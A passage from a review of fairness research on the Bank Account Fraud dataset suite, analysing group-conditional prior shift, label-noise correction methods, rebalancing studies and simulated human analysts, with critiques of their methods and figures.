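*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that if only the fraud rates within groups change, a fixed model with a fixed threshold keeps the same FPR and TPR in each group, while its precision changes. Variant II nearly meets this condition, because selective sampling changes how many fraudulent rows each age group has but not what those rows look like. A model trained on the base dataset should therefore keep its ratio of 0.3 on Variant II, which helps explain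 the similarity between the two datasets.

This explains only part of the result, because Jesus and colleagues retrained their models on each dataset and reset the threshold. With half the applicants now in the older group, a base model at its old threshold would flag about 7% of honest applicants, well over the 5% limit. It is still surprising that retraining on a much stronger link between age and fraud did not push the ratio lower.

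By the same theorem, changing the fraud rates in the test data cannot by itself improve a fixed model's ratio, so the improvement on Variant I probably came from training on data in which age no longer predicted fraud.

The same ratio can also correspond to different FPRs for each age group, depending on the dataset. In Variant II, where the groups are equally large, a ratio of 0.3 and an overall FPR of 5% mean that the models flag 7.7% of honest older applicants and 2.3% of younger ones. Both figures are lower than on the base dataset at the same ratio.

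*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) extends this work from perfect fairness to degrees of unfairness. It shows that if a model's scores match actual fraud rates overall, a weighted sum of several kinds of unfairness equals the model's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of fraudulent cases and its share of legitimate ones. Older applicants account for about 37% of fraudulent applications and 23% of legitimate ones in the base dataset, against 83% and 50% in Variant II. For the same error, the weighted sum is therefore more than twice as large in Variant II, even though the FPR ratio there is no worse.

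### When the bias changes over time

Models caught less fraud on Variant IV than on Variant II. Jesus and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the training months that no longer held in the test months. The different mix of fraud cases may be enough to produce the drop. About five-sixths of the fraud in Variant II involves older applicants, compared with only half in the test months of Variant IV. If a model caught 60% of fraud in the older group and 35% in the younger on both variants, its overall TPR would be about 56% on Variant II and 47.5% on Variant IV.

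The loss was much larger between Variants III and V, and fairness did not improve in return. Models trained on Variant V learn to rely on two columns that help detect fraud among younger applicants, but those columns later stop helping.

The ranking of models also changed between datasets. Jesus and colleagues tracked the five models that caught the most fraud on the base dataset and found they were not necessarily the best on the others, especially Variants IV and V, where several other configurations combined fairness and performance better. They conclude that a model chosen in stable conditions may do worse than expected when conditions change.

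That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the reshuffling was due to the changing bias. The top five of 100 models usually rank that high partly by luck, so some would probably have ranked lower even on a second sample of the base dataset. Repeating the training with different random seeds would have given an idea of how much the rankings change by chance, but Jesus and colleagues did not do that here either.

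*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews studies of neural networks in which changing only the random seed caused large swings in measured fairness. The choice of test data can matter too. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), applying a simple fairness threshold revealed a violation against one small group in only about half of 20 random splits. BAF's age groups are far larger, so the split should matter less. The seed's effect is easy to check by running Feedzai's public notebook a few times with different seeds and seeing whether the same configurations still rank highest.

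## What later fairness studies did with the datasets

Later studies went beyond the fairness-blind models that Jesus and colleagues had tested. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, changed the mix of applications that a model learns from. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, and Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, tried to correct wrong labels in the training data. Alves and colleagues added simulated fraud analysts who review some of the model's cases.

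| Study | Dataset | Older group | Training and test data | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yalcin and colleagues | Base | 50 or over by their description, but only 4.27% of rows | 90% training, 10% test | Share of older applicants flagged, divided by share of younger ones |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Variant II | 50 or over, with the age column shuffled | Random split | Lower group's share flagged, divided by the higher |
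| Sulaiman and Roy | Variant II | 50 or over, with the age column shuffled | Random split | Lower group's share flagged, divided by the higher |
| Alves and colleagues | One of the six (they do not name it) | 50 or over | Split by month | Predictive equality ratio |

Only Alves and colleagues used the suite's own measure. The other three studies aimed for demographic parity, which holds when a model flags the same share of each group, counting honest and fraudulent applicants together. This goal is awkward when fraud rates differ between groups. On the base dataset, a perfect detector would flag 1.8% of older applicants and 0.9% of younger ones, so it would fail demographic parity even though it refused no honest applicants.

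### Rebalancing the training data

Yalcin and colleagues call the base dataset "doubly imbalanced" because fraud and older applicants are both rare. They trained four ordinary classifiers (logistic regression, naive Bayes, random forest and a support vector machine) on four samples. One kept the original proportions, one had equal numbers of older and younger applicants, one had equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate applications, and one balanced both. The training data held only 1,332 fraudulent applications from older people, so the fully balanced sample could include only about 5,300 of the 900,000 rows. On each sample they also ran learning fair representations (LFR), an established method that re-encodes the data to hide which group each applicant belongs to.

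When the training data kept its original proportions of fraud and age groups, only naive Bayes flagged anyone. It flagged older applicants three times as often as younger ones, and almost 16 times as often in a separate run on the full training data. Balancing the age groups alone did not help. When half the training rows were fraudulent, the ordinary classifiers caught 72% to 79% of fraud and flagged older applicants 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as younger ones. Yalcin and colleagues consider ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 acceptable.

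LFR had a similar ratio, 1.18, but its precision was only 2%, compared with 76% to 82% for the ordinary classifiers. This comparison is almost certainly invalid, because the figures fit test sets with different fraud rates. On the fully balanced sample, logistic regression had a precision of 77%, a TPR of 76% and an accuracy of 76%, which requires a test set in which about half the rows are fraudulent. At a fraud rate of 1.1%, which LFR's figures fit, the same precision and TPR would give an accuracy of about 99.5%.

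The balanced figures imply that logistic regression wrongly flagged about 23% of legitimate applications. On data with the original fraud rate, its precision would therefore be about

$$\frac{0.011 \times 0.76}{0.011 \times 0.76 + 0.989 \times 0.23} \approx 0.035$$

That still beats LFR, but by a point or two instead of 75. Refusing 23% of honest applicants also far exceeds the 5% limit that banks typically set.

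Yalcin and colleagues then looked for less drastic mixes. They used three settings between 0 and 1: $\alpha$ moves the age groups towards equal size, $\beta$ moves the share of fraud towards a half, and $\gamma$ closes the gap between the groups' fraud rates. For example, $\alpha$ sets the share of younger applicants in the new sample $D'$ to

$$\frac{|p'|}{|D'|} = \frac{|p|}{|D|}(1-\alpha) + 0.5\alpha$$

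where $|p|/|D|$ is their original share. The program tried all combinations in steps of 0.1, then searched in steps of 0.01 around the best five. It scored each one by how far the flagging ratio fell from 1 and how far the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predictions and true labels, fell from its maximum of 1.

The best mix depended on the algorithm. Random forests did best with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate rows and almost unchanged age groups. Logistic regression did best with the original share of fraud and age groups about halfway to equality.

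During the search, the chosen models had flagging ratios between 0.93 and 1.01. On a test set of 100,000 rows the ratios fell to between 0.51 and 0.78, so all five models flagged older applicants less often than younger ones, even though fraud was 3.5 times as common in the older group. These ratios are all outside Yalcin and colleagues' own acceptable range, although they call the deterioration expected and acceptable. The search had probably fitted chance patterns, because each of its test sets had only 1,000 rows, with about 43 older applicants, of whom perhaps one or two were fraudsters. With the same method, the ratios deteriorated less on vehicle insurance claims, where 6% of cases are fraudulent. The four ordinary classifiers kept ratios between 0.88 and 1.00 on the larger test set.

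### Who counts as older

The older group in this study makes up only 4.27% of the rows and has a fraud rate of 3.5%, compared with 23% and 1.8% in the BAF paper. Yalcin and colleagues define the group as "50 or over", but their program probably selected only ages strictly over 50. Because the datasets record age in ten-year bands, that would leave out everyone in their fifties.

The fraud rates are consistent with this explanation. If people aged 60 and over are 4.27% of applicants and have a fraud rate of 3.5%, people in their fifties must have a rate of about 1.4% to give the BAF paper's average of 1.8%. That rate is plausible because it falls between the rates for younger and older people.

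A missing equals sign in the code can thus shrink the group of "older applicants" from almost a quarter of the dataset to one person in 23. It also changes the expected unfairness. Going by the fraud rates alone, the predictive equality ratio would be about 0.28 instead of 0.50. Two studies could therefore report very different fairness for the same model, even if both describe their groups as people over and under 50.

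### Correcting wrong labels

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at Feedzai, designed Fair-OBNC to find and reverse wrong labels before a model can learn from them:

1. The program trains a set of classifiers on random resamples of the data, optionally without the age column.
2. It lists the applications whose recorded label the classifiers reject, with the clearest rejections first. In the voting version, the margin is $(2v_y - v)/v$, where $v$ is the number of classifiers and $v_y$ the number that agree with the label. If one classifier in ten agrees, the margin is −0.8.
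3. For each age group, it calculates how many labels must change to bring the group's fraud rate close to the overall rate.
4. It works down the list and reverses a label only if that narrows the gap, stopping when it reaches the target or a preset limit.

The method it extends, OBNC, simply reverses a fixed number of labels from the top of the list.

To measure success, the researchers needed data whose correct labels they knew. They mixed the months of Variant II together and shuffled its age column, so that being "older" was unrelated to fraud or any other feature. They then reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of labels in the older group only, in separate trials for fraudulent applications, legitimate ones and both.

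About 99% of applications are legitimate, so reversing 20% of those labels raises the older group's apparent fraud rate from about 1% to 21%. The table shows the share of all labels that were right after correction in the trial on legitimate applications. The "no correction" row follows from the design because the noise affects half the applicants. Massaging is an older method that also changes labels to even out the groups.

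| Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.5% | 95.1% | 90.1% |
| OBNC | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Massaging | 97.4% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| Fair-OBNC | 97.9% | 96.1% | 92.4% |

OBNC made far more labels wrong than it corrected. Massaging removed about half the false fraud labels in the older group but gave a similar number to honest younger applicants, so there was no overall improvement. Fair-OBNC was the only method that did better than leaving the data unchanged, and its gain was modest.

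This happens because the program's fairness target pulls both age groups toward the overall fraud rate in the damaged data. At 20% noise, that rate is about 11%, so the program lowers the older group's rate from 21% and raises the younger group's from 1%, even though the true rate in both is about 1%. It reduced the share of honest older applicants labelled as fraudsters from 20% to 11.3%. But it also labelled 3.8% of honest younger applicants as fraudsters, although their labels had all been correct, and marked 24% of the older group's real fraudsters as honest.

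Models trained on the corrected data were still fairer. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained LightGBM models, flagged the top 1% of scores in a clean test set and averaged the results over 50 random configurations. On average across the noise levels, Fair-OBNC raised the demographic parity ratio by 150% compared with training on the noisy labels, though the models caught slightly less fraud. A much simpler method, which resamples the rows until both groups have the same fraud rate, did about as well except at 10% noise.

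Sulaiman and Roy reused the shuffled data, with noise on both kinds of label, and kept Fair-OBNC's rule for how many labels to reverse. Their method, GFLC, chooses the labels differently. It links each application to the ten most similar ones and gives it a score:

$$\text{score}_i = 0.2\,(1-M_i) + 0.6\,L_i + 0.2\,\Delta DP_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the classifier's confidence, $\Delta DP_i$ is the gain in demographic parity from reversing the label, and $L_i$ measures disagreement with the neighbours:

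$$L_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j)^2$$

The label $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for more similar applications. Before scoring, two rounds of discrete Ricci flow strengthen links that are strong compared with those around them and weaken the others.

GFLC's confidence term favours applications for which its classifier's prediction is uncertain, whereas Fair-OBNC starts with labels that its classifiers contradict with high confidence. GFLC's fairness term probably affects the ranking little, because reversing one label among hundreds of thousands barely changes a group's fraud rate. The ranking must therefore depend mostly on the neighbour term.

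In Sulaiman and Roy's tests, GFLC produced better models than Fair-OBNC at every noise level, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random fraudulent application above a random legitimate one. GFLC's AUC was 0.874, 0.843 and 0.799 at 5%, 10% and 20% noise, against 0.813, 0.783 and 0.752 for Fair-OBNC. At 5% noise, GFLC's demographic parity ratio stayed near 1 at every threshold, while Fair-OBNC's fell to about 0.05 at the highest threshold. But the comparison favours GFLC, because Sulaiman and Roy tested one fixed GFLC configuration against the average of 50 random Fair-OBNC configurations, including poor ones that nobody would deploy.

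Neither experiment shows what label correction would do for real older applicants. When ages are shuffled, as in Pombal and colleagues' test of unequal fraud rates, the other features no longer predict age, so withholding the group column is enough to even out the treatment of the two groups. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues accept that ignoring age may not be enough when other features reveal it. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven fairness methods across 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The results of all seven depended partly on how well the other features predicted the protected attribute.

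### Adding human reviewers

Banks often have staff check applications that a model flags as suspicious. Public data on such decisions are scarce, so Alves and colleagues simulated 50 analysts. They trained a LightGBM model on the first three months, used the fourth to set its threshold and had the analysts work alongside it from then on. In each batch, the system refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts and accepted the rest.

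Standard analysts relied on the model's score and about a dozen features. "Sparse" analysts used fewer features, "model-agreeing" ones relied heavily on the score, and "unfair" ones were more likely to refuse honest older applicants. The researchers also varied the batch size, the share of cases sent for review, the number of absent analysts and how work was distributed, which gave 300 scenarios in all.

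They measured cost as the number of missed frauds plus 0.054 times the number of false positives. Refusing 19 honest applicants therefore counts about as much as missing one fraudster. The ranges below are for cases assigned to analysts at random.

| Team | Cost | Predictive equality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| All four types | 746–768 | 0.29–0.30 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 0.30–0.31 |
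| Sparse | 752–766 | 0.28–0.29 |
| Model-agreeing | 813–816 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Unfair | 712–736 | 0.19–0.23 |

Every team lowered the cost, but only the analysts who tended to agree with the model made the system fairer than the model alone. The unfair team had the lowest cost, so a bank that chose its reviewers by this measure would have picked the most biased ones. A possible reason is that, in the formula for the analysts' errors, any feature that makes an analyst more likely to refuse honest people also makes that analyst less likely to miss fraudsters. Analysts who distrust older applicants therefore catch more fraud in the group where it is most common.

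Alves and colleagues also trained a model to predict each analyst's mistakes and used its predictions to assign cases. With a mixed team, this method had a higher cost than random assignment, between 765 and 790. It helped with the unfair team, where the best version had a cost of 682, the lowest in the study, and a ratio of 0.24.

The design limits how much reviewers can improve fairness, because they never see the applications with the top 5% of scores. A legitimate older applicant in that group cannot have a rejection overturned. A larger limitation is that the analysts are simulated. The program takes the correct label and reverses it with a probability that depends on the features and the model's score. The simulated analysts therefore have information about each case that the model lacks, and the researchers chose how much. The lower costs result from that choice and are little evidence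 of how real analysts would perform. Alves and colleagues say that a real system would need data from real experts, and warn that their simulated experts may exaggerate bias if they rely on features correlated with age.

### Income, employment and changing data

These four studies compare only age groups, and none reports using Variants IV or V, where the bias changes over time. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nasif, Jahin and Mridha, 2025) covers all six datasets and tests fairness by age, income and employment status. It uses a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses much as nerve cells do, and an automated search that rewards both fraud detection and fairness. It reports a TPR of 90.8% at a 5% FPR, with a predictive equality ratio above 0.98.

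These numbers are hard to reconcile with other work. Most of the earlier BAF results that Nasif and colleagues list lie between 47% and 57%, and Jesus and colleagues reached only 75.4% on the bank's real records. A better model could explain a jump of more than 30 points, but so could an error, such as copies of the same fraudulent rows in both the training and test data. Other researchers should reproduce the result before anyone measures new models against it.

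The results from an earlier spiking network by Perdigão and colleagues are more believable. Nasif and colleagues report that it caught 47% of fraud at the same FPR and kept fairness above 90% across the protected attributes. If that is right, a model can come close to equal treatment on BAF while catching perhaps ten percentage points less fraud.

### How widely researchers use the suite

Groups outside Feedzai, in Turkey, Germany, Estonia, Bangladesh and the United States, have worked with BAF. Feedzai has also made the datasets easier to use. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a free Python toolkit that runs fairness experiments from start to finish, with 15 methods and 11 built-in datasets, including those from BAF. Several of the toolkit's developers also created BAF, so its inclusion is not an independent endorsement.

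BAF is missing from FairGround, the collection of 44 datasets that Simson and colleagues assembled for their comparison of fairness methods. The omission appears to be a result of timing rather than rejection. They took their list from a 2022 survey of datasets already in use and added a newer set of census data, but BAF was not released until the end of 2022.

Older datasets still dominate at least one part of fairness research. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 papers and found that 48 used Adult, 37 used German Credit and 30 used COMPAS, despite the known flaws of all three. BAF is not among the nine datasets it lists, the least common of which appeared in five papers. The search required the words "software" and "fairness", so it favoured software engineering and would have missed much of the machine-learning research where BAF is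 more likely to appear.
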